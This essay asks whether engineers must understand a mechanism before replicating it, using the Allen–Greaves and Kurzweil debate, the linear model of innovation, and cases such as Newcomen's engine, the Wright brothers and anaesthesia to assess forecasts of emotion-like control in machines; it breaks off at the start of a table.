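# Does a mechanism have to be understood before engineers can replicate it? Lags between science and engineering, and forecasts of emotion-like control in machines

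## What is being claimed when engineering is said to wait for science?

Technology forecasters estimate when people will be able to build something that nobody can build yet. They use trends in cost and performance, surveys of specialists and the record of earlier inventions. Many also assume that scientists have to work out how a thing operates before engineers can make one. If so, a poorly understood mechanism must be far from being replicated, and forecasters only have to estimate when scientists will understand it. Historians and economists of innovation have disagreed about this assumption for decades.

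Whether anyone has to understand a complex mechanism before engineers can replicate it matters for forecasts of emotion-like control in machines. Emotions steer the behaviour of animals. A frightened animal, for example, stops eating, watches for danger and gets ready to run. Engineers could try to give machines control mechanisms that serve the same function. If understanding has to come first, they will have to wait for a full scientific account of fear.

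People built and rode bicycles without waiting for an explanation of why a moving bicycle stays upright. John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885 had the layout that is still usual, with two wheels of similar size, a chain to the rear wheel and steering at the front. Francis Whipple published equations for a bicycle's balance in 1899. In 2011 Kooijman and colleagues built a riderless test bicycle that balanced itself without the two effects that textbooks had usually credited, the gyroscopic action of the wheels and the trailing contact point of the front wheel.

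### The terms

A mechanism is a set of parts that interact in an organised way to produce an effect. Examples include an engine that turns heat into work and a brain circuit that produces hunger. Explaining a mechanism means saying which parts matter, how they act on one another and why the effect follows.

People can have a procedure that works without any of that. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the working procedure prescriptive knowledge and the account of why it works propositional knowledge. Plainer names for these are know-how and know-why. Starley had a great deal of know-how about bicycles, and Whipple later explained some of why they work.

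The lag is the number of years from the scientific explanation to the first working device:

lag = year of the first working device − year of the explanation

The lag is positive when the explanation came first and negative when the device did. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained nuclear fission in early 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, so the lag was nearly four years. For the bicycle it was minus 14 years if Whipple's equations count as the explanation, and minus 126 if the explanation had to wait for the 2011 experiment. People can usually agree on roughly when a device first worked, but the date of the explanation depends on how complete an explanation they require. A forecaster who requires a more complete one will date it later and find more negative lags.

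There are three grades of replication, from loosest to closest. The first reproduces an effect by other means, as an aeroplane flies like a bird but with fixed wings and an engine. The second also reproduces the organisation, as a machine would if its wings flapped, folded and twisted like a bird's but were driven by motors instead of muscles. The third is an exact copy, which would match the bird part by part, down to whatever level of detail turned out to matter.

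The grades require different amounts of know-why. Aeroplanes have flown for more than a century, yet researchers are still finding out how birds fly. UC Davis' *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* describes work that identified large, previously unknown factors in birds' aerobatics, including the way a bird changes how its body tumbles in mid-manoeuvre. Those findings could help an engineer who wants an aircraft as nimble as a bird, but engineers didn't need them to carry passengers across an ocean. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes a similar point through an imaginary debate. In it, a sceptic about flying machines objects that birds flap while the machines use propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones and muscles may be too coarse to model how a bird flies. Both objections would matter to someone copying a bird, but they didn't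 prevent engineers from building aeroplanes.

The forecast is about the last term, "emotion-like control mechanism". This is an internal state, set by an evaluation of the situation, that changes a system's priorities, attention and actions. When a rabbit sees a hawk, its brain registers a threat and enters a state that outlasts the glimpse of the hawk. During that state, feeding matters less, and the rabbit scans the sky and freezes or bolts. A thermostat registers cold and turns on the heating, but it doesn't meet the definition because it has no competing priorities to reorder and nothing that resembles attention.

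The definition implies nothing about whether a machine feels anything. It also requires only a fairly low degree of replication. The machine must have a state that sits between evaluation and behaviour and does these jobs, which is a small part of the organisation found in animals. Engineers may build that state in any material and by any method.

### Allen and Greaves's argument

The clearest statement that engineering must wait for science comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had predicted that the world would reach a "singularity" around 2045, after which ever smarter machines would surpass all human capabilities. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might occur one day but thought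 it would be "a very long time coming". Their argument has the following steps.

1. A machine that surpasses the human mind needs smarter software as well as faster hardware. Running today's software faster will not do.
2. Nobody can create that software without first having a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Scientists have barely begun to acquire that understanding.
4. They will acquire the rest slowly and irregularly, because each advance reveals more that needs explaining.
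5. So they will not have the understanding by 2045.
6. So engineers will not have the software by 2045.

The general form of the theory-first argument replaces software with any complex mechanism: engineers cannot build it until scientists have explained how it works, scientists are far from explaining it, and so it is far off. Step 2 states the general principle. Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes the essay's claim that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

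Allen and Greaves call the process in step 4 the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. Allen and Greaves consider the brain an extreme case because evolution and environment have refined each neural circuit individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they conclude that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They add that discoveries do not arrive on schedule. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, lists the surprises they had in mind, such as the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, the arrangement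 of the cortex in columns, and the brain's capacity to rewire itself.

Kling thinks the same brake operates in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton had mostly uncovered complexity that nobody knew was there. Both could be right, since physicists after Newton had far more to explain than their predecessors but could also calculate the path of a cannonball. The brake can therefore slow complete understanding of a system without slowing work on the part an engineer wants to use.

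Let E be the year in which scientists explain a mechanism and D the year in which engineers first build a working version. The lag is D − E. Step 2 is the claim that this lag cannot be negative. Given this claim, anything that delays E also delays D, so evidence that neuroscience is slow is also evidence about the date of the machine. Without this claim, E sets no lower limit on D, even if neuroscience takes five hundred years.

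So the complexity brake can't establish the conclusion by itself, even though it gets most of the supporting detail. AI Impacts says the controversy is about speed, meaning whether research on brains or on AI will move fast enough. Claims about speed are open to dispute, but the claim of dependence in step 2 needs defending at least as much.

*The dark side of cognition hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more guarded claim that if AI researchers want to reproduce the computations behind human thought, they will first need a fairly thorough grasp of how people think. The "if" makes the claim much easier to accept, because reproducing the organisation of the mind does require knowing what that organisation is. The condition does not apply to someone whose goal is only a machine that gets the same results.

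### The linear model

Allen and Greaves could more or less assume that engineering depends on science because this idea has long been common in science policy. Scholars call it the linear model of innovation, in which innovation starts with basic research, passes through applied research and development, and ends with production and the spread of the product through the economy.

People usually trace the model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research in the Second World War. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, a report to the US president, Bush (1945) argued for federal support of basic research, which he called "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that new products and processes rest on new principles and conceptions that researchers develop "in the purest realms of science". He accepted that "Yankee mechanical ingenuity" could greatly advance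 the technical arts in the nineteenth century, though even then it built largely on the discoveries of European scientists. He thought mechanical skill was no longer enough by 1945.

The National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, stated the idea more rigidly. Its second annual report described basic research, applied research and development as a sequence in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress, *Innovation is not linear*).

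Historians disagree about where the model came from and whether anybody believed it in this simple form. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, finds the model in Bush's report and treats the pacemaker claim as one of the report's two canons. Godin (2009), in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, denies that Bush was the source and attributes the model to many authors over several decades. The earliest version Godin identifies dates from 1928, when Maurice Holland of the US National Research Council described a "research cycle" that led by steps from basic research to commercial products. Holland used the cycle in a campaign he was running to persuade industrialists to open laboratories.

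Holland also made forecasts, writing that the work of today's laboratory is "the commercial product of next year", a lag of plus one year. Holland expected that trained observers would soon predict an industry's future from trends in its research, using formulas as simple as those of cotton and wheat traders. Holland inferred from busy laboratories that products were near. In the theory-first argument, Allen and Greaves applied the same reasoning to the opposite case and inferred from unfinished science that a product was far off.

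Members of the committees that prepared material for Bush's report disagreed more than the later slogan suggests. Backhouse and Maas studied how two historians of science and two economists worked together on one of those committees, and found conflicting models of science there. In 1991 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote that everyone knew the linear model was dead, and called it "economically naive and simplistic in the extreme" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022).

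In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, the historian of technology David Edgerton remarks that no academic would openly advocate the linear model, in which science comes first and invention follows, yet he finds it embedded in the histories that academics write. His own account often reverses this order. Edgerton (2008) argues that industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and semiconductors, and that universities followed. Works in Progress takes a middle position, holding that science is in an important sense the foundation for invention, but that the two influence each other far more than a naive version of the model allows.

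For forecasting, the dispute over who believed what matters less than a difference in scope. Bush was writing about whole economies over long periods. Basic research could set the pace of technology overall even if engineers build many particular devices before anyone has explained them. Step 2 of Allen and Greaves's argument concerns one particular mechanism, so it does not follow from a claim about technology overall.

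### Needed for what?

The claim that engineers need to understand a mechanism first leaves out what they need the understanding for. Writers on both sides shift between at least three ways of completing it.

The building claim is that nobody can make any working version of a thing without understanding it. Allen and Greaves make this claim when they write that without a deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software". The reliability claim is that people can make something that works sometimes without understanding it, but cannot make it work predictably or know when it will fail. The improvement claim is that people can make the thing without understanding it, and perhaps make it dependable, but progress will sooner or later stop. Bush made this claim when he wrote that industrial development "would eventually stagnate" if researchers neglected basic science for long. The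 National Science Foundation made it too, warning in its report that applied work without basic research would yield only minor refinements of obsolete equipment.

Beer shows why the three claims need separate evidence. People brewed it for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and they could not explain why some batches went bad. In 1883 Emil Christian Hansen, at the Carlsberg brewery's laboratory in Copenhagen, grew pure yeast from single cells and traced spoiled beer to wild strains, which the brewery could then keep out. This is good evidence for the reliability claim, because understanding the cause fixed a fault that had persisted through centuries of practice. It does not support the building claim, because Hansen was improving a product that already existed, and beer's long history counts against the idea that brewers needed the biology to make it.

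Bicycles are evidence against the improvement claim, at least over a short period. Makers added air-filled tyres within a few years of Starley's Rover, well before Whipple's equations. This does not show whether improvement could have continued for a century without theory, and Bush's "eventually" allows for a long delay. It also does not show that a maker without theory could have predicted which new frame would wobble at high speed, which is a question of reliability.

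If nobody can build a working version of a device without understanding it, then nobody can build a reliable version without understanding it, since a reliable version is a working version. But needing to understand a device to make it reliable does not imply needing to understand it to make it work. Nor does needing science to build the first version imply needing new science to improve it. Even if nobody could have built a nuclear reactor without the physics of fission, engineers who had the physics might have improved their reactors for decades by trial and error, or they might have needed new science at every step.

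Each claim also bears on a different forecast. The building claim, if true, limits how early the first working device could appear. The reliability claim bears on when people could safely depend on one, and the improvement claim on how good it could become. Stories of erratic early machines are evidence about reliability, so they don't show that the first machine must be far away.

The building claim is the easiest of the three to test. If it is stated without limits, a single device that worked before anyone explained it, such as the bicycle, is enough to refute it. A defender can fairly reply that the claim concerns complex mechanisms and that a bicycle is a simple one. But the defender then needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on knowing in advance which devices needed a theory. If "complex" just means "too hard to build without understanding", the claim is true by definition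 and has no predictive value.

### Kurzweil's reply and the three routes

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title the essay had borrowed. The reply, which Al Fin quotes at length, makes several arguments that bear on different steps.

One concerns trends. Allen and Greaves had pointed out that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it with thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Individual inventions, he argued, are similarly unpredictable, while overall price and performance follow a steady path. He added that when one approach runs out, as the shrinking of vacuum tubes did, researchers come under pressure to find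 the next. Al Fin replied that Kurzweil seemed to infer that all future problems would be solved because past ones had been. Kurzweil also does not derive the regularity of invention from individual inventions, as physicists can derive the regularity of a gas from the statistics of its molecules. In any case, a trend in the price and capacity of computers is a trend in hardware, and Allen and Greaves had already granted in step 1 that hardware alone would not suffice.

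Kurzweil argued that if every neural circuit were unique, as Allen described, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down. The genome holds that design, but by Kurzweil's count it contains only tens of millions of bytes of information. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so each byte has to account for one million to ten million of them. That is possible only if the brain's structure is highly repetitive, and Kurzweil pointed to about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum.

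This argument directly challenges the complexity brake, and it has some force against the picture of a brain with no regularities to find. But it proves less than Kurzweil wanted, because a short description can still be hard to understand, just as it can be hard to work out what a dense page of computer code will do when it runs. Kurzweil also conceded that experience adds a great deal of information to what the genome supplies, and Allen and Greaves had named environment alongside evolution as a source of the brain's variety. He replied that AI systems can learn from experience too.

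Both arguments are reasons to expect understanding sooner, and neither is an objection to step 2. Kurzweil even endorsed a version of that step, and denied having proposed to simulate a brain from the bottom up without grasping how it processes information. He said researchers would need to understand each type of neuron in detail, learn how functional modules connect, and then use those findings to guide the design of intelligent machines. He touched on the case against step 2 only in passing, when he remarked that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If that is so, AI did not have to wait for brain science in those cases, and the speed of brain science matters much less than either side had supposed.

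AI Impacts' reconstruction of Allen and Greaves' argument lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. On this reading, Allen and Greaves hold that none of them will succeed by 2045.

Researchers who take the route of understanding accept that engineering depends on science, but they dispute step 4, the claim that the pace is slow. Most of Kurzweil's reply takes this position.

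Those who want to duplicate a brain dispute step 2. Cannon (2011) did so in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, six days before Kurzweil's reply appeared. Cannon argued that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand, and that the resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially. On this view, a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would think even if nobody knew how, just as people do now. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they say that for someone who wants to simulate bird flight "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient", because one must also know how everything functions together. Cannon replied that scanners would come to record activity over time as well as structure.

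The two sides are partly talking about different levels. Someone can copy a brain without a theory of cognition, much as someone can photocopy a page without knowing its language. But a simulation has to compute what each part will do next, so the modeller needs to know how the parts behave. Duplication therefore still requires know-why about the components, though not about the whole. This weakens step 2 but does not eliminate it, and the complexity brake may still operate at the level of neurons and synapses.

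Building from scratch departs furthest from step 2, since it drops the brain as a model and aims only at the same effect. AI Impacts reports Allen and Greaves's objections that AI research seemed far from success, was not improving exponentially, and would meet a complexity brake of its own. These objections are all about speed, and they may have been reasonable in 2011. But in making them, Allen and Greaves treat building from scratch as possible, if slow, which makes explaining human cognition one way to get the software rather than a precondition for it.

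If understanding the brain were the only route to the software, a one-in-five chance of understanding it by 2045 would limit the chance of having the software by then to one in five. If there are other routes, the chance can be higher. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three routes has a one-in-five chance and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The routes are unlikely to be independent, and the more they tend to succeed or fail together, the closer the figure is to 20 per cent. To justify a low forecast, a forecaster therefore has to show either that the other routes are slow too or that they depend on the same missing science.

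AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not offered enough to settle the matter. Allen and Greaves described progress only in qualitative terms, and "slow" and "far to go" cannot give a date without some measure of how much work remains and how fast it is going. Developers building AI from scratch could do that work while neuroscientists were still doing theirs, and after 2011 they did a great deal of it without a finished science of cognition.

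## Did the steam engine, the aeroplane and the telescope come before their theories?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave a prize talk at NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He said the field had become a kind of alchemy, full of methods that worked for reasons nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this was insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artifacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding".

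LeCun wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought this happened because theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. As a warning, he wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because no theorem guaranteed that training them would succeed, even though they worked well in practice.

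*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) explained that Rahimi and his co-author meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that gets practical results. They wanted more controlled experiments, cared less about more theorems, and had not asked anyone to stop building. In one example from the talk, a model stopped training properly after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. A colleague later found that the new procedure rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches speed researchers up and fix immediate problems.

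Rahimi and Recht were worried about reliability and improvement. LeCun's history challenges a different claim, that engineers must understand a mechanism before they can build it, which Allen and Greaves had made but Rahimi and Recht had not. Five examples that LeCun chose himself can't establish that devices "almost always" come before their theories. They can show whether engineers ever build a complex device before its theory exists, provided it is clear which theory is meant.

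Two dates are reasonable starting points for measuring the lag. One is the date of the full theory, which derives the device's behaviour from general principles. The other is the date of the partial knowledge that the builders used, such as a single principle, a table of measurements or a report that something has a certain effect.

### Air pressure and Newcomen's engine

The earliest Newcomen engine for which historians have firm evidence pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley Castle, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Thomas Newcomen was an ironmonger, which meant a skilled metalworker as well as a dealer (Gardner, *Raising water by fire*). His engine filled a vertical cylinder with steam, then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a heavy beam, and the other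 end lifted the pump rod.

Anyone who knows that air has pressure can easily calculate the engine's force, and from it the power, without considering heat. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* gives the first cylinder a diameter of 21 inches and an effective vacuum of about half an atmosphere, or 7.35 pounds per square inch. The piston's area was about 346 square inches, so the force was about 2,500 pounds. At 14 strokes a minute, each about six feet long, that is roughly six horsepower.

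Scientists had worked out the necessary physics in the previous century. In 1630 Giovanni Battista Baliani found that a siphon would not carry water over a rise of more than about 34 feet, and asked Galileo why. Gasparo Berti tested the limit with a tall lead pipe in 1643. The next year Evangelista Torricelli repeated the test with mercury, and reasoned that the atmosphere pushes liquid up into an empty space and can lift only a column that weighs as much as the air does. Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin then looked for ways to make air pressure do work. In 1690 Papin published a design in which a piston descended when steam condensed beneath it.

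Ferguson, a historian of technology, calls this sequence "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine. Crawford (2017) agrees, arguing that a tinkerer who knew no science would not have guessed that a vacuum could drive a piston.

On the other side, Howes's *The origins of the steam engine* describes a long line of devices that used heat and suction before anyone understood a vacuum. Philo of Byzantium drew water up a tube by cooling trapped air in the third century BC. By 1606 Jerónimo de Ayanz had invented an engine that used steam to push water out of mines, and in the late 1630s the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff was trying to raise water on a large scale by condensation. These inventors did not need Torricelli's work on air pressure, but Kalthoff ran into the 34-foot limit on suction without knowing the reason for it, and none of these machines had a piston with a working stroke driven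 by air pressure. Air-pressure science therefore seems to have mattered for Newcomen's kind of engine, though not for every machine that raises water with steam.

Nobody knows how much of it Newcomen had learned. An encyclopaedia article of 1797 claimed that the physicist Robert Hooke had corresponded with him and pointed him towards Papin's work, and Crawford repeats a version of the story. Gardner reports that later researchers searched the same Royal Society archives and could not confirm it. Ferguson assumes that Newcomen knew what Papin had published. According to a Swedish engineer who knew the early engines, Newcomen discovered the advantage of spraying water inside the cylinder by accident, when a leak let some in and the piston came down so hard that it broke the chain and smashed the cylinder's bottom.

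Measured from Torricelli in 1644, the lag to Newcomen's engine is plus 68 years. Measured from Papin's design it is plus 22.

### What Watt took from Joseph Black

Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam. In 1763 James Watt, the instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, began to repair a model of one with a two-inch cylinder that stopped after a few strokes. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) attributes the fault to the model's cylinder, which had a thicker wall for its width than a full-sized engine's. Cold water chilled the wall on every stroke, and new steam condensed on it until the metal was hot again, so each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume in steam.

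Watt had to cool the cylinder to get a good vacuum, but this wasted fuel. If he kept it hot to save steam, some of the condensed water boiled again in the low pressure and spoiled the vacuum. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. He patented the idea in 1769 and completed a successful full-sized engine in 1775. It used about half as much fuel as the best Newcomen engines for the same work.

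While Watt was experimenting, Joseph Black, a professor at the same university, was measuring what he called latent heat, the heat that ice absorbs as it melts, or water as it boils, without getting hotter. Black later told his students that his discovery had helped the public by "suggesting to my friend Mr Watt" the improvement to the engine. After Black's death, his editor, John Robison, went further and said Watt owed the invention to Black's teaching. Some modern writers still make a similar claim. Crawford (2018), following a history of energy, says that Watt's understanding of latent heat "led directly" to the separate condenser.

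John Lienhard of the University of Houston takes the opposite view in *Watt and Black*. He says that Watt came across latent heat in his own experiments, before he had a name for it, and told Black, who then explained it. Watt had bubbled steam into cold well water and found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of water to the boil. If the well water started at 50 degrees Fahrenheit, the steam gave up enough heat to warm its own weight of water by 6 × (212 − 50), or about 970 degrees. The modern figure is also about 970, and Black's measurement was 810.

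Watt gave his own account in an 1814 letter written to correct Robison, which a journal printed after his death as *History of the Origin of Mr Watt's Improvements on the Steam-Engine*. He had been "at a loss to understand" why so little steam heated so much water, and understood latent heat only after asking Black. The theory helped him calculate how much cold water and steam an engine needed. But Watt wrote that it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made". The improvements rested on the old fact that cold bodies condense steam and on a newer one, that water boils at low temperatures in a vacuum. Watt credited the newer fact to experiments by William Cullen and others.

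Watt was recalling events from half a century earlier, and inventors have reasons to play down what they learned from others. But he wrote warmly of Black, acknowledged what he had learned from him, and could cite Black's testimony in a patent case that Watt was "the sole inventor". His account also fits the design, since the dilemma about the cylinder's temperature can be stated without mentioning latent heat. Black's theory probably helped Watt see how much steam was being lost, and Cullen's result probably mattered more for the remedy.

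Who is right makes little difference to the lag, which is positive either way. The 1775 engine came 11 years after Black's experiments of 1764 and 18 years after Cullen's report, which *James Watt, Instrument Maker* dates to 1757. Neither finding was a theory of engines, and Cullen's was an observation about boiling liquids that Watt could use without a deeper explanation.

### Carnot asks for a limit

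Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Carnot, a young French engineer, complained in 1824 that their theory was "very little understood" and that people still improved them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much they could be improved.

Carnot imagined an ideal engine that takes in heat at one temperature, gives it out at a lower one and returns to its starting state. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) sets out his central principle, that the ratio of work to heat in this cycle depends only on the two temperatures. In the modern form, with temperatures in kelvin:

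maximum efficiency = 1 − (lower temperature ÷ higher temperature)

For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the Carnot limit on efficiency is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines turned less than 1 per cent of the heat from their coal into work, so builders could make large gains without knowing that a limit existed.

Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's book with founding the science. Yet Carnot wrongly thought that heat passed through an engine as water passes over a waterwheel, with as much leaving as entered, when in fact the engine turns some of the heat into work. Rudolf Clausius combined Carnot's principle with the conservation of energy in 1850, and later used that principle to define entropy. In the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, Lienhard writes that thermodynamics gained a solid footing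 only after 1850, and Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the steam engine to around 1860.

LeCun is therefore right about thermodynamics. Newcomen's engine came 112 years before Carnot's theory and 138 years before Clausius's. Engineers also began the next big improvement before Carnot wrote. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick wanted to drive a piston with high-pressure steam and let the steam escape, and he asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power that would lose. Giddy answered at once that it would lose one atmosphere of pressure, whatever the pressure of the steam. Crawford rightly takes this as another case of science guiding an inventor, though the science was still Torricelli's work on air pressure.

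### The Wrights' tables and the theory of lift

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Two years earlier they had nearly lost heart, because their 1901 glider gave only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The number k gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate that faces it. The lift coefficient describes how well a wing of a given shape lifts at a given angle. The Wrights had used 0.005 for k (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), as engineers had since the eighteenth century. Their lift coefficients came from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who had published his measurements in 1889.

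In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, from a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. It held balances made from hacksaw blades and spoke wire. One balance compared the lift on a small metal wing with the push of the same wind on flat plates, so it gave the lift coefficient directly, without Smeaton's coefficient (k) or an exact wind speed. Another compared drag with lift. The brothers tried as many as 200 shapes and measured nearly 50 in detail at a series of angles.

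Lilienthal's table proved roughly right for the wing he had tested, but the Wrights had applied it to a different shape. The accepted value of k was badly wrong, and they had already worked out from their glider flights that it should be about 0.0033. They also found that long, narrow wings lifted much better than short, broad ones. The span of their 1901 glider was about three times the wing's depth from front to back, and the span of their 1902 glider was more than six times the depth.

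The Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at an airspeed of around 30 miles per hour. With a lift coefficient of 0.5 and the corrected k, the formula gives a wing area of about 500 square feet, close to the 510 they built. The old k gives only 330. The Wrights used the same kind of data to design their propellers, which they treated as wings moving in a spiral.

The formula and the tables give the amount of lift to expect but don't explain where it comes from. The theories that engineers generally knew in 1903 were poor at both predicting lift and explaining it. A method that went back to Newton treated air as separate particles striking the underside of a wing. For a flat plate tilted five degrees to the airflow, it gives a lift coefficient of about 0.015, whereas the later theory gives about 0.55 for a very long wing. Mathematicians had better equations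 for fluids, but when they left out friction, the equations predicted no drag on a body in a steady stream, as Jean d'Alembert had pointed out in 1752.

Wilhelm Kutta, a mathematician in Munich, published a calculation of the lift on a thin curved wing in 1902. Lilienthal's glides had prompted the work, which is just the order of events that LeCun describes. There is no sign that the Wrights knew of it. In 1906 Nikolai Joukowski proved a general result in Moscow:

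lift per unit of span = air density × speed × circulation

Circulation measures how much faster the air moves over the top of the wing than underneath. Kutta and Joukowski fixed its value by requiring the air to leave the sharp rear edge smoothly. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, which explained drag and why a wing loses lift when it tilts too far. In 1918 he published a theory of wings of finite length, in which air spilling around the tips reduces lift and adds drag. Engineers could now derive from theory the advantage of long, narrow wings, which the Wrights had measured 17 years earlier.

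The first flight came 14 years after Lilienthal's measurements (a lag of plus 14) and 15 years before Prandtl's wing theory (minus 15). It came one year after Kutta's paper and three years before Joukowski's theorem, so the sign of the lag depends partly on which piece of the theory counts as the explanation. LeCun later put the point more carefully. In an abstract for a workshop, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), he wrote that aerodynamics "largely followed" the aeroplane, and called empiricism legitimate but inefficient.

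The aeroplane is better evidence than the steam engine against the claim that engineers must understand a mechanism before they can build it. Newcomen's contemporaries could explain the main effect in his engine, which was air pressure pushing on the piston, whereas the Wrights had no sound explanation of lift and relied on measuring it.

### Telescopes, radio and computers

LeCun told a lecture audience that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics, according to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019). But the most important part of the optics was explained within a few years. Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle maker, applied for a patent in 1608, and Galileo built his own telescopes the next year. In 1611 Johannes Kepler explained how a pair of lenses produces an enlarged image, and proposed a better arrangement. In 1637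 René Descartes published the exact law for how light bends when it enters glass. Spectacle makers had been grinding both kinds of lens since long before the telescope, and Giambattista della Porta had written in a popular book of 1589 that combining them could make distant things look larger and clearer, though nobody has shown that Lipperhey read it.

For radio, LeCun picked information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. It gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages, and Guglielmo Marconi didn't need it to build his device. The theory of radio waves came 30 years before the device. James Clerk Maxwell published his equations in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in 1888 while testing them. Marconi read about Hertz's experiments and sent his first signals over a useful distance in 1895.

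The computer also came before much of its theory. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any computation, given suitable instructions. Engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory in 1948, though historians disagree about how much the computer's design owed to Turing's paper. Much of what universities now teach as computer science came later, including the theory of how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, which took shape around 1965.

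Thermodynamics, information theory and the theory of computational difficulty deal largely with limits on what any engine, channel or program can do. People naturally asked about the best possible engine only after they had engines, and a device that works before anyone knows its limits refutes only a very demanding version of the claim that understanding must come before building. Allen and Greaves wanted an account of how the mind works, which is closer to Torricelli's explanation of suction than to Carnot's limit on engine efficiency.

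### Anaesthesia

LeCun's list did not include general anaesthesia, which has gone unexplained for longer than most of his examples. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from the man's neck. Within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. Humphry Davy had suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery because it dulled pain. Surgeons knew that people who breathed ether became insensible and later woke up, but nobody knew what either substance did to the brain.

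Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, at about the concentrations that put animals to sleep, and researchers turned their attention to proteins. The evidence that anaesthetics act on proteins is now strong for some injected drugs. Propofol and etomidate strengthen the action of a receptor that quietens nerve cells, and in 2003 researchers reported that mice with one altered amino acid in that receptor were much less sensitive to both drugs.

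The explanation of anaesthesia is still incomplete in 2026. Inhaled anaesthetics such as ether and its successors act on many proteins, and researchers have not settled which of those actions matter most. Ketamine and xenon work mainly through different receptors from propofol. Researchers also do not agree on how changes in single cells add up to a loss of consciousness, a question that depends on what consciousness requires.

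Meanwhile, anaesthetists made the procedure far safer. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and attributed about one death per 1,560 anaesthetics to the anaesthetic itself. American estimates for the early 2000s are closer to one in 100,000 operations, though the studies count deaths differently. Much of the gain came from better monitoring, equipment and training, so this case is also evidence against a strict form of the reliability claim.

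But a defender of Allen and Greaves could reasonably reply that Morton found a chemical that interferes with an existing mechanism rather than building one, and it is usually easier to switch something off than to make it. Anaesthesia shows that people can control a process in the brain for 180 years without fully explaining it, but it is weaker evidence that they could construct such a process.

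### How the starting point changes the sign

The table gives one reasonable pair of dates for each case.

| Device | Partial knowledge | Lag in years | Fuller theory | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
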